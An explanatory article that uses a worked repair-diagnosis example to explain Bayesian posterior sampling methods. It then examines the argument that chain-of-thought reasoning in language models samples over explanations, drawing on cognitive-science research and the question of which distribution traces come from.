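# Chain-of-thought reasoning as posterior sampling over explanations

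## Hidden causes, posteriors and ways to sample from them

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) writes out intermediate text before it gives its final answer. Writing this text takes extra computation, but on many problems it makes the answer more accurate, even though the model receives no new information. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this. One explanation, from Bayesian statistics, is that the model uses the text to search at random through candidate explanations and favours those that fit, so that its answers come close to the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign. Statisticians call this kind of random search posterior sampling, and they had worked out most of its theory before language models existed.

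### Bayes' rule

Suppose a machine has stopped because of a fault in the battery, the fuse or the motor, and the technician cannot see which. She knows from past repairs that the battery is the cause in 60% of breakdowns, the fuse in 30% and the motor in 10%. She presses the start button and hears a click, then nothing. A machine does this 10% of the time when it has a flat battery, 50% when it has a blown fuse and 90% when it has a burnt-out motor.

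The faulty part is a hidden variable: a quantity that nobody observes but that would account for what they do observe. Write h for the hidden variable and e for the evidence, here the click. Each possible value of h is a candidate explanation. The prior, P(h), is the probability of an explanation before the evidence. The likelihood, P(e | h), is the probability of the evidence if the explanation holds. The technician wants the posterior, P(h | e), which is the probability of the explanation after the evidence. As Speagle (2019), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods*, shows, Bayes' rule follows from writing the joint probability of h and e in two ways, as P(h | e) × P(e) and as P(e | h) × P(h). Setting the two equal and dividing gives

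P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

The denominator P(e) is the probability of a click, whatever the cause. To find it, the technician multiplies each part's prior by its likelihood and adds up the products.

| Faulty part | Prior | Probability of a click | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Fuse | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Motor | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
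| Total | 1.0 | | 0.30 | 1.0 |

The battery had the highest prior but ends up with the lowest posterior. A burnt-out motor best predicts the click, but it remains less probable than a fuse fault because motors so rarely burn out. Speagle warns that a result is only as good as the model and priors behind it. If the repair records are wrong, the technician's posterior will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

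People usually want a posterior so that they can average over it. Suppose the technician carries spare batteries and fuses in her van but no motors, and a customer asks whether she can fix the machine today. Two explanations lead to the answer "yes", so its probability is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Statisticians call this marginalising, which means adding up the probability of an answer over all the explanations that lead to it.

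Sampling from a posterior also differs from picking its peak. A technician who always names the most likely part will say "fuse" every time she hears the click, while one who samples will say "fuse" 50% of the time, "motor" 30% and "battery" 20%. The sampler's first guess is right less often (38% of the time, against 50%), but over many cases the frequencies of her guesses approximate the whole posterior.

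### Why exact posteriors get out of reach

With three parts, the sum in the denominator has three terms. If the explanation is instead a piece of text, such as a diagnosis or a worked solution, the sum has a term for every possible text. Language models cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at the order of 10,000 tokens and a few paragraphs of English at the order of 100 tokens, which allows about 10,000^100, or 10^400, different texts. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. Baptista and colleagues note that finding the single likeliest text is intractable because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. The denominator of Bayes' rule is no easier to compute, since it is a sum over the same set.

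The numerator is often still easy to compute, since a program only has to multiply one explanation's prior by its likelihood. The result is the posterior up to a constant, which is enough to show that the fuse (0.15) is two and a half times as probable as the battery (0.06) without computing the total of 0.30. Monte Carlo methods, which replace exact sums with random draws, make use of this. If the draws come from the target distribution, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many draws cut the error by a factor of ten. This holds however complicated the explanations are, but getting draws from the right distribution is hard.

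### Rejection sampling and importance weighting

The crudest method only requires simulating breakdowns. It draws a faulty part from the prior and simulates whether a machine with that fault clicks. If the machine clicks, the method keeps the part; otherwise it discards the part and draws again. In 1,000 simulated breakdowns, about 600 machines have a bad battery, 300 a blown fuse and 100 a dead motor. About 60, 150 and 90 of these click, respectively. The 300 kept parts are therefore in the proportions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which is the posterior.

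This is a case of rejection sampling. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas, 2024) describes the general method, which uses a target distribution f and a proposal distribution g that is easy to draw from. Given a constant M such that f never exceeds M × g, the sampler draws from g and accepts each draw with probability f/(M × g). On average, it accepts one draw in M. With the prior as the proposal, the smallest M that works here is 3, because the motor's posterior is three times its prior and no other part has a larger ratio. The sampler accepts every motor, five fuses in nine and one battery in nine. It keeps a third of its draws, slightly more than the 30% kept by simulating the click.

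A rate of one in three is workable for a single machine, but it falls quickly as machines are added. If the technician has twenty such machines on her bench, all clicking, and wants to draw a joint explanation for all of them, the rate is one in 3^20, or about one in 3.5 billion. Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas call this the curse of dimension. Detailed evidence causes a related problem, because a simulation will almost never match it exactly. A common remedy is to accept near misses, which speeds up the sampling but makes the result approximate.

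Importance weighting avoids the waste by keeping every draw from the prior and weighting it by its likelihood. If ten draws fall exactly as the prior predicts, with six batteries, three fuses and one motor, the battery weights sum to 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, the fuse weights sum to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the motor has a weight of 0.9. Dividing each by the total of 3.0 gives the posterior again, with 0.2 for the battery, 0.5 for the fuse and 0.3 for the motor.

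The ten weighted draws carry less information than ten draws from the target itself would. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. Here it is about 5.6. When the proposal is far from the target, one draw can carry almost all the weight, and the effective sample size drops towards 1 even with thousands of draws. This usually happens in high dimensions. Dividing by the total weight also introduces a small bias, which shrinks faster than the random error as the number of draws grows.

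### Metropolis-Hastings

Rejection sampling and importance weighting draw each explanation independently, while Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) keeps a current explanation and repeatedly proposes changes to it. Nicholas Metropolis and collaborators published the basic idea in 1953, and W. K. Hastings generalised it in 1970.

Suppose the current explanation is the fuse. The algorithm picks one of the other two parts at random, with equal chances, and here it proposes the battery. The product in the table is 0.06 for the battery and 0.15 for the fuse, a ratio of 0.4. The algorithm accepts the move with probability 0.4, and otherwise stays with the fuse and counts it a second time. It always accepts a proposed move from the battery to the fuse, because that ratio is above 1. The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels in the ratio, so the algorithm doesn't need it.

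Once the chain's distribution reaches the posterior, it stays there instead of drifting further towards the fuse, because moves between any two causes are equally frequent in both directions. This property is called detailed balance. For example, the chain spends half its time at the fuse, proposes the battery in half of those steps and accepts 40% of the proposals, so 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10% of all steps go from fuse to battery. It spends a fifth of its time at the battery, proposes the fuse in half of those steps and always accepts, so 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all steps go back. The same holds for the other two pairs.

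If some moves are proposed more often than their reverses, the acceptance ratio for a move from x to z must be corrected to f(z) × q(z, x) / (f(x) × q(x, z)), where q(x, z) is the probability of proposing z from x. Without the extra factor q(z, x) / q(x, z), the chain would visit some explanations too often merely because they are proposed more often.

A chain's starting state affects its early draws. If the chain starts at the battery, the chance of being there after one step is zero, because both moves away from it always succeed. After two steps the probabilities are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.23, already close to the target. Convergence can take very long on large problems, and Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas point out that diagnostic tests can reveal a failure to converge but cannot guarantee convergence. A chain may explore one cluster of good explanations thoroughly and appear to have converged without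 visiting a second cluster, separated from the first by a stretch of bad explanations. Successive draws also resemble one another, so a thousand steps usually provide less information than a thousand independent draws would.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Evidence often arrives in stages. Suppose the technician opens the casing and smells burning. The probability of this smell is 0.1 if the battery is faulty, 0.4 if the fuse is and 0.6 if the motor is, and given which part is faulty, the smell is independent of the click. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) handles staged evidence by keeping a set of candidate explanations, called particles, and updating them at each stage.

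We start with ten particles from the prior: six batteries, three fuses and one motor. We weight them by the click, as in importance weighting. We then resample by drawing ten new particles from the weighted ones, so heavy particles tend to leave several copies and light ones tend to disappear. On average, the new population has two batteries, five fuses and three motors, all with equal weight. When we weight these by the smell, the batteries total 0.2, the fuses 2.0 and the motors 1.8. Normalizing gives 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45, the exact posterior given both the click and the smell.

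Most applications add a step between resampling and weighting, in which each particle moves or grows. If the hidden thing changes over time, as the position of an aircraft does, each particle takes a random step forward. If the hidden thing is a sequence, each particle is an unfinished sequence and gains its next piece. The method can then drop poor beginnings early and use the computation to extend better ones.

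Resampling can only copy existing particles. Ten draws from the prior contain no motor about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and in the workshop example, where particles never change, reweighting cannot then bring the motor back. Resampling can also eliminate a beginning that looks poor but would have turned out well. Larger populations make both problems rarer, but SMC still relies on importance weights, and Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas note that it often performs poorly in high dimensions.

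### Amortised inference

All the methods so far do their work after the evidence arrives, and start over for each new machine. Amortised inference does the work in advance. Before any customer calls, we simulate a very large number of breakdowns, drawing each faulty part from the prior and its symptom from the likelihood. We then train a neural network that takes a symptom as input and outputs a probability for each part, with a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the true part. Among the simulated machines that click, 20% have a bad battery, 50% a blown fuse and 30% a dead motor, and the average penalty on these machines is lowest when the network outputs exactly those probabilities. A network that has trained well enough therefore produces the posterior in a single quick step.

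Training may take an enormous amount of compute, but it happens once and is spread over every later question, which is why the method is called amortized. An MCMC chain can run longer to get a more accurate answer on a hard case, but a single pass through a fixed network has no such option. The network may also be badly wrong about symptoms unlike any in its training data.

### Language models as distributions over texts

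A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

P(x1, x2, ..., xL) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × ... × P(xL | x1, ..., xL−1).

A language model is, in this sense, a distribution over texts. The first phase of training brings this distribution close to that of a huge body of human writing.

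Drawing from the distribution is simple. The program starts with the user's prompt, draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. As Baptista and colleagues note, this yields an exact draw from the model's distribution over continuations of the prompt, without rejecting or weighting samples. This works only when the condition is on the beginning of a text. To draw a text conditioned on how it *ends*, the program would have to compute the intractable sum over everything that could come in between.

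Users can also change how random the draws are, usually by setting the temperature, τ. The program raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model is about to name the faulty part and gives "battery", "fuse" and "motor" the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. At temperature 1, it samples with those probabilities. At temperature 0.5 they become about 0.11, 0.66 and 0.24, and at temperature 2 about 0.26, 0.42 and 0.32. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing the most likely next token is called greedy decoding, and here it would produce "fuse" every time.

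Greedy decoding can miss the most likely text. For example, the first token might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, with ten equally likely endings after A and only one after B. Greedy decoding then chooses A and produces a text with probability 0.06, even though the text starting with B has probability 0.4.

### Traces, reasoning models and repeated attempts

A trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes between the question and its final answer. If a user describes the dead machine and asks which part is faulty, a model may answer "fuse" immediately. Or it may first write that flat batteries seldom click, that a dead motor would click but is rare, and that a fuse fits both the sound and the repair record, before giving the same answer. The model draws tokens in the same way in both cases, but in the second, the answer depends on the trace as well as the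 question. Some researchers therefore treat the trace as a hidden variable in its own right and write it z.

Users first obtained traces by including an instruction such as "explain your answer" or worked examples in the prompt. Developers later trained reasoning models, which produce long traces without being asked. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 among these models. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training.

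Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is an important part of training such models. The model attempts a question several times, producing a trace and a final answer each time. A program checks the answers, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the traces that led to correct answers more probable and the others less probable. In the basic form of RLVR, the program checks only the final answer, so a muddled trace that reaches the correct answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

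Researchers measure what a model can do in several attempts with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the battery was at fault. A model that draws from the posterior names it in one attempt out of five, so ten attempts include the right answer 89% of the time, while a model that decodes greedily answers "fuse" all ten times. The ranking of two models can depend on k. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k, while one that solves every problem with probability 0.3 scores 30% at k = 1 and 97% at k = 10.

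A high pass@k shows that correct answers turn up among the attempts, but a separate method has to pick them out. One option is a majority vote over the final answers, which marginalises over the traces by counting. Another is a verifier, usually a second model that scores attempts. Ji and colleagues distinguish outcome verifiers, which are trained only on whether the final result is correct, from process verifiers, which are trained on whether each step is correct.

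A developer with a fixed token budget can therefore use it on many short attempts in parallel or on one long trace. Parallel attempts are independent draws, so they can run at the same time and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, but none can build on what another has found. In a long trace, every token depends on all the earlier ones. This lets the model return to a candidate, check it and replace it, but an early mistake also stays in the text and can distort everything after it. Tree search is a compromise that extends several partial traces side by side and uses a score to choose which to continue.

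## The argument that thinking longer is sampling over explanations

The argument that a model's reasoning is posterior sampling has five steps:

1. To answer many questions, one has to find the hidden cause that accounts for the evidence.
2. Training on text gives a language model an approximate joint distribution over causes, evidence and conclusions.
3. When the model answers immediately, its answer is an amortised guess at the posterior.
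4. When it writes a trace first, it draws candidate explanations and keeps those that fit.
5. So more thinking brings the answer closer to the posterior.

No single text seems to make the whole argument. Philosophers and psychologists, writing about people, developed the ideas of hidden causes and of thought as sampling, and language model researchers added the rest piecemeal. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) may come closest. It treats a text as evidence about the hidden sequence of thoughts behind it, and models thinking as sampling such sequences from an approximate posterior.

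### Hidden causes and the distribution over texts

The philosopher Gilbert Harman held that all inference is inference to the best explanation, though in deduction the explanation is arguably trivial, as Kiefer reports in *Literal Perceptual Inference* (2017). This view suits the diagnosis of a dead machine with three possible faults, but it suits multiplication badly, since nothing in the world is hidden and only one answer has any probability. One can still apply the argument to arithmetic by taking the trace z as the hidden variable instead of a cause h, but the posterior is then over ways of writing out a solution, not over states of the world such as faults in a machine. Much of the training with verifiable rewards uses problems that, like multiplication, have no hidden cause, such as mathematics with a known answer.

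To illustrate the claim about training, suppose a model learns from thousands of repair reports. If every report lists the symptom before the fault, the model's next-token probabilities after "it clicks" already approximate the posterior, so it doesn't need to search. If every report lists the fault first, the model learns how common each fault is and which symptoms follow from it, and it has to invert those probabilities to make a diagnosis. In both cases, the joint distribution of faults and symptoms determines the posterior. However, this distribution is over reports, not breakdowns, so if mechanics are more likely to write up a burnt-out motor than a flat battery, even a model that samples perfectly will diagnose burnt-out motors too often.

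Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* defines a person's probability for an event as roughly the proportion of times that their intuitive model of the world would produce it. This definition also applies easily to a language model's beliefs. If the model names the fuse in half of its draws, its probability for the fuse is 0.5, whatever number it gives when asked.

Tenenbaum (2026), who has built Bayesian models of human thought for twenty-five years, is sceptical of this step. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, he argues that brains can model the world before they have any language, and he doubts that a system that learns only to predict patterns will reliably learn to model the world too. In his group's prototypes, a language model translates a description into a small probabilistic program, and inference then runs on that program. If he is right, a language model's distribution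 over machines may be poor even when its distribution over sentences about them is good.

### Un-amortisation

A network trained only on questions and answers, without the steps in between, learns a shortcut from one to the other, and most of the computation happens during training. In informal discussion online, researchers have tentatively suggested that test-time reasoning reverses this. They called it "un-amortisation" because the model does the computation when the question arrives, by writing out the steps that the shortcut skips. People in the same discussion were unsure how far the statistical term applies, since training on pairs of questions and answers is also ordinary supervised learning. It counts as amortised *inference* because the quick answer replaces a longer computation that somebody could have carried out.

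Developers can also convert in the other direction, by letting a model reason at length and then training a network to give the resulting answers at once. Similarly, AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, searches ahead from a position and then trains its network to predict the outcome of the search.

The term refers to when the computation happens and gives little information about how it works. A random search through explanations uses computation at question time, but so does a step-by-step derivation with no randomness, and many researchers think that traces help mainly because they allow more steps in series. Either process could improve the posterior. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B-it recovers a simple posterior exactly with its reasoning switched on. It more likely calculated the answer than sampled it, because a few random draws would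 leave some error.

So the argument depends on its fourth step, that the model draws candidates and keeps the good ones. The literature on language models is less definite about this step. Baptista and colleagues consider it natural to treat thoughts as latent variables (another name for hidden variables) and describe test-time reasoning as inference on a limited budget. But they say the goal of this inference is to maximise an evaluation metric, and a search for the highest score need not sample explanations in proportion to their posterior probability.

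*A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* separates predictive samplers, which generate thoughts forwards, from explanatory samplers, which generate the thoughts behind a text given the whole text. The difference matters because later evidence changes the posterior over earlier thoughts, which the paper calls posterior drift. In the workshop example, the probability that the motor was at fault rose from 0.3 after the click to 0.45 after the burning smell, although the fault itself had not changed. A model writing a trace can use the whole question but not the reasoning it has yet to write, so an explanation it adopts in the first line may fit poorly by the tenth. A sampler would then have to go back and replace it.

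### Sampling in human thought

The idea that minds infer hidden causes dates back at least to the nineteenth century, when the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that what we perceive is the conclusion of an unconscious inference from the stimulation of our senses. Psychologists have since built Bayesian models of perception, language, causal judgement and much else. These models often predict average behaviour well, but individual behaviour looks different, and the sampling hypothesis began as an explanation of that gap.

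*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reviews a case in which people learned from examples to sort items into two categories, then classified new items. The share of people who put an item in a given category matched a Bayesian model that averages over all possible sorting rules, weighted by their posterior probabilities. But when Goodman and others looked at how more than 100 individuals had classified seven test items, the individual patterns didn't fit that model. Each person seemed to have used only one or a few rules, and the rules were distributed across people in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

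Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people for everyday predictions, such as the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the median of the correct posterior. The spread of guesses also matched the spread of the posterior, with some exceptions, such as human life spans, where the guesses were too tightly bunched. If everyone had computed the best answer and added a little noise, the guesses would have clustered around that answer.

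Mozer, Pashler and Homaei object that these predictions are averages over many individuals. They built a simple heuristic in which each person knows only a few past cases, and two cases per person were enough to account for the data. They consider this a different theory from the Bayesian account, though they would have counted it as a version of that account if it had taken about twenty cases per person.

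Vul and colleagues reply that a sensible Bayesian would often take only a few samples. In a choice between two options where the likelier one is right with probability p, someone who knows the full posterior always picks that option, and so is right with probability p. Someone who draws k samples and follows the majority picks it with some probability q, and so is right with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, guessing blindly is right 50% of the time, one sample gives about 67%, three give 70%, five give 71%, and the full posterior gives 75%. Since samples take time that could go to other decisions, one sample per decision is optimal whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling, if an error loses as much as a correct choice gains.

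If a language model's trace only collected such draws, most of the benefit on a yes-or-no question should come from the first few, and thousands of further tokens should add little. Questions with many possible answers leave more room for improvement. The calculation also assumes that a person can draw from the posterior. On a hard problem, most of the work may go into getting a single good draw.

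### Why few samples lead to anchoring

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, drop that assumption. They observe that people come close to Bayes' rule when an experimenter lists the hypotheses, but make systematic errors when they have to think of the hypotheses themselves. Their model generates hypotheses with a short Metropolis-Hastings chain that starts at whatever hypothesis the question mentions and mostly proposes similar ones. The judged probability of a hypothesis is the share of steps the chain spends on it.

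The workshop example shows how this produces anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to stay near a suggested starting point. Suppose a customer asks, "Is it the battery?" and the technician's chain starts there. If she stops after three draws, counting the first, the battery's average share of the draws is 0.42. If the customer asks about the fuse instead, the battery's average share is 0.13. The evidence is the same in both cases, and the battery's true posterior probability is 0.2. With ten draws, the chain that starts at the battery gives it a share of about 0.25, so the bias shrinks as she keeps thinking.

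Other errors follow from the same mechanism. Dasgupta and colleagues simulate a patient with fever, nausea and fatigue, using eight diseases that can occur in any combination, which makes 256 hypotheses. The model gives a higher probability to "food poisoning, stomach flu, or any other gastrointestinal disease" than to "a gastrointestinal disease", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. The longer description starts the chain at likely diseases that it might otherwise have missed. If the question instead mentions unlikely examples, such as gastroenteritis and stomach cancer, the judged probability falls. A chain that starts at a poor hypothesis accepts almost any proposal, so it soon moves to respiratory diseases. Psychologists had observed both effects in people, and earlier models that explained the first could not explain the second.

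Dasgupta and colleagues then ran four experiments. They produced both effects within a single experimental design, as the model predicts, but the results only partly confirmed its predictions about time pressure and mental load. This weakens the case for applying the theory to language models, because longer reasoning corresponds to the prediction that more time brings judgements closer to the posterior. An earlier experiment by Dougherty and Hunter does support that prediction, since extra time reduced the effect of naming likely examples.

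*Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (Sanborn and Chater, 2016) argues that the brain need not represent or calculate probabilities, because a system that only draws samples can behave like a Bayesian. Such a system can still do badly when asked for a probability. *Probabilistic biases meet the Bayesian brain* (Chater, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) suggests that samples from memory or mental simulation could explain several classic biases, including anchoring and the habit of judging events as likely because examples come easily to mind.

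The evidence for this is good but indirect. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) compared a sampling model of probability judgements with a rival account. The two make equivalent average predictions for simple events and for "and" and "or" combinations of them, but differ on conditional probabilities. In two new experiments, the sampling model better predicted people's average judgements of conditional probabilities. Which model better predicted the distribution of individual responses depended on the assumed number of samples.

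### What the comparison with people can establish

The human research shows that the argument is coherent. A system can approximate a posterior by sampling, without storing any probabilities, so a language model whose stated probabilities are poor might still be sampling well. The research also gives experimenters specific patterns to look for, such as a bias towards the first candidate explanation that is weaker in longer traces.

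The argument can't show that language models sample over explanations, and finding human-like errors in them would be weak evidence that they do. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so if people write down anchored estimates, a model that imitates them will produce anchored estimates too, whether or not it runs anything like a Markov chain. Experimenters who give models and people the same inference tasks have to account for this.

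Random variation in answers is also much weaker evidence of posterior sampling in a language model than in a person. When people's guesses are spread out like a posterior, sampling is a good candidate explanation. A language model's answers vary because the program draws each token at random, and a user can remove the variation by setting the temperature to zero. So variation alone isn't evidence that the model is sampling from a posterior over explanations, though the shape of the variation could be if it matched a posterior that the experimenter had worked out independently.

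### Three claims of different strength

People who say that reasoning is inference may mean quite different things. The weakest version is the descriptive claim, that one can write the model's reasoning as inference over a hidden variable. For a question x, a trace z and an answer a,

P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(a | x, z),

where the sum runs over all traces. This is true, but it is true of anything that produces some text and then an answer. A program that prints a random limerick and then tosses a coin to choose between "yes" and "no" satisfies the equation exactly. Nothing that a model writes could refute it.

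Adding Bayes' rule to the description doesn't help unless someone fixes the prior and the likelihood beforehand. Suppose a model ignores the click and still names the battery as the fault 60% of the time. That is perfect Bayesian inference if we assume all three faults are equally likely to cause a click. Kiefer defends human rationality in the same way, suggesting that people who neglect base rates are reasoning optimally about a problem in which the base rate is 0.5. That may be fair to say about people, but a theory that can explain any error this way can't predict which errors will occur. The descriptive claim is useful only as notation for stating the stronger claims precisely.

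The distributional claim is that, over many runs, the model's answers are distributed like a posterior that the researcher specified in advance. This claim can be tested and found false. Suppose a researcher gives a model the workshop's repair statistics and the click, and samples 1,000 answers at temperature 1. The model should name the battery about 200 times, the fuse about 500 and the motor about 300. If it names the fuse 950 times, the claim is false for that model and that task. The argument about thinking longer also requires the gap between the answers and the posterior to narrow as traces lengthen, so a gap that stays the same or widens would refute it.

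Accuracy is a poor test of whether a model samples from the posterior, because a model that always names the fuse is right more often than one whose answers match the posterior. Reasoning could therefore make a model more accurate while moving its answers away from the posterior, so a rising benchmark score doesn't by itself support the claim that reasoning is posterior sampling.

The procedural claim is that the steps of the trace carry out a sampling algorithm. In the trace, the model would have to propose candidate explanations, compare them with the evidence, and keep or drop them at rates that depend on how well they fit. A researcher can test this by inserting a bad candidate into a trace and checking whether the model drops it more often than a good one, or by deleting the discussion of a candidate and checking whether the answers change. The claim is false if candidates survive regardless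 of fit, or if the answers are the same without them. These tests require reading the trace and restarting the model from an edited version, so researchers mostly run them on open-weight models.

Neither of these claims implies the other. An amortised network can match a posterior without any search, and a short Markov chain can produce badly biased output even though it is a sampling procedure. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that all correct sampling algorithms give the same results with unlimited samples and differ only when samples are few. Identifying which algorithm a model follows, if it follows one, therefore requires examining the errors it makes with limited computation.

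### Literal and as-if inference

Economists often say that people choose *as if* they were maximising something, without claiming that anyone does the calculation. Kiefer asks what more it would take for a process to literally be inference. He was writing about perception, but his conditions are general. The system's states must be able to be true or false, and the transitions between them must tend to preserve truth, in counterfactual cases as well as the actual one. Following Harman, he adds that the process should make the whole set of beliefs more coherent while changing as little of it as possible.

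Kiefer doesn't require reasoning to be conscious or deliberate. The philosopher Paul Boghossian has a stricter account, in which a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Kiefer replies that people sometimes reach conclusions against their will, or wake from a nap with the solution to a problem, and that these still seem to be cases of reasoning.

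His clearest example of literal inference is a network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983. Each unit stands for a hypothesis and is either on (true) or off (false). A unit turns on with a probability that depends on the units connected to it, and the formula for this probability has the same form as Bayes' rule. The unit's threshold corresponds to the prior, and its connections correspond to the weight of the evidence. As the units keep updating, the network settles into combinations of hypotheses that fit both the input and one another.

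Kiefer contrasts this with the Helmholtz machine, a later network that can go from input to interpretation in a single upward pass. He thinks this pass arguably falls short of true inference in Harman's sense, because prior expectations play no active part in it. An immediate answer from a language model resembles the single pass, and a trace in which the model returns to earlier candidates resembles the settling network. The resemblance is loose, because one pass through a language model involves many layers, and some weighing of alternatives could happen there without appearing in the text.

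The sentences in a trace meet the first of his conditions, since "the battery is flat" is either true or false. The counterfactual condition is harder to meet. If the model rules out the battery because the machine clicked and flat batteries seldom click, it should not have ruled it out had the machine been silent. A model that has only learned that diagnoses usually start by considering and dismissing one suspect would rule out the battery either way. Even a model that meets this condition may not be sampling. Harman's reasoner looks for the *most* coherent view, which is closer to always naming the fuse than to naming each part in proportion to its posterior probability.

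The weakest premise is probably that the model keeps the explanations that fit. In rejection sampling, a program computes the acceptance probability and discards the rejected candidates. Tenenbaum describes a prototype in which a language model proposes pieces of a world model and a separate probabilistic step reweights them. An ordinary trace has no such step. The model draws one token after another, nothing outside the model accepts or rejects a candidate, and the bad candidates stay in the text with the good ones. "Keeping" an explanation can only mean that later tokens build on it more often than on its rivals. Training may well have made them do so, but it is an open question whether they do it in the proportions that Bayes' rule requires. The answer depends partly on which distribution the trace comes from.

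## Which distribution an ordinary chain of thought is drawn from

A model that reasons before answering writes a trace z first and an answer y second. Its probability of giving a particular answer to a question x is therefore a sum over every trace it could have written:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

This is the equation from the descriptive claim, with the answer now written y, as in most of the literature. An early source is *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022). It treats the question, the thought and the answer as random variables whose values are pieces of text, and describes chain-of-thought prompting, verifiers and tool use as programs built from such variables.

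The sum over traces has too many terms to compute, but it is easy to sample from the distribution it defines. The model generates a trace and an answer as usual, and if the trace is discarded, the answer is an exact draw from P(y | x).

In an ordinary chain of thought, the model writes the trace z from the question x before there is an answer y, without checking it or comparing it with other traces. The trace is therefore a sample from P(z | x). *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) calls this distribution the conditional prior and reserves "posterior" for P(z | x, y), the distribution of traces once the answer is known.

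Users often lower the temperature or exclude unlikely tokens, so the traces come from a modified version of the model's distribution. Training on checked answers also changes the distribution. In both cases, the model still generates the trace forwards from the question, without being given the final answer.

### The likeliest trace and the likeliest answer

Suppose we ask a model how many machines a technician repairs from Monday to Friday if she repairs three a day, and it can write only three traces. It miscounts the days and multiplies 3 by 4 with probability 0.40, multiplies 3 by 5 with probability 0.35, and adds 3 five times with probability 0.25.

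The most likely trace ends in the wrong answer, 12. The correct answer, 15, is still the most likely answer overall, because two traces lead to it and only one leads to 12. Its total probability is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. Sampling once at temperature 1 therefore gives 15 in 60% of cases, but searching for the most probable text always gives 12.

Statisticians call the peak of a posterior the MAP estimate, for "maximum a posteriori". In the blog post *From zero-shot decoding to grand-canonical reasoning*, Nicolini (2026) calls the most likely answer a *marginal* MAP estimate, because one has to sum over the traces before looking for the peak. According to Dohan and colleagues, the most common approach in 2022 was to search for the single most likely trace and use it in place of the sum. In our example, that approximation gives the wrong answer.

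Nicolini also compares the total weight behind each answer with and without traces. Allowing traces can only add weight to an answer, since every trace that leads to it adds some. But wrong answers gain weight too, so accuracy improves only if the right answer gains proportionally more than the wrong ones.

### Four distributions that people call the posterior

The claim that reasoning samples from "the posterior" could refer to any of four distributions. One is over causes in the world, P(h | x), such as the probability of each faulty part given the click. The repair-count problem has no hidden cause, so this distribution does not apply to it. The other three are over traces, and the table shows how each changes the probabilities in the example.

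| Trace | Answer | Ordinary draw | Given the answer 15 | Given a passed check | Power distribution, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies 3 by 4 | 12 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Multiplies 3 by 5 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Adds up 3 five times | 15 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

If someone supplies the answer, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of traces that lead to it:

P(z | x, y) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z) / P(y | x).

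In the example, conditioning on the answer removes the trace that ends in 12 and rescales the others. The result is a true posterior, with the answer as the evidence. Like any distribution over texts with a fixed ending, it is hard to sample from token by token, though Hu and colleagues point out that scoring a finished trace is easy. A model answering a new question has no known answer to condition on, so methods that sample from this distribution are used mainly in training.

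A check can take the place of a known answer. If v = 1 means that the checker accepts a trace, the distribution of accepted traces is proportional to P(z | x) × P(v = 1 | x, z), where z includes the final answer. In the table, the checker is assumed to accept 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, which leaves the answer 12 with a probability of 0.14. This is also a true posterior, but it is conditioned on the trace passing the check, not on its being right. A wrong program can pass a finite set of tests, for example, as Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *When More Sampling Hurts*. Only a checker that accepts exactly the traces ending in the right answer gives the same distribution as conditioning on that answer.

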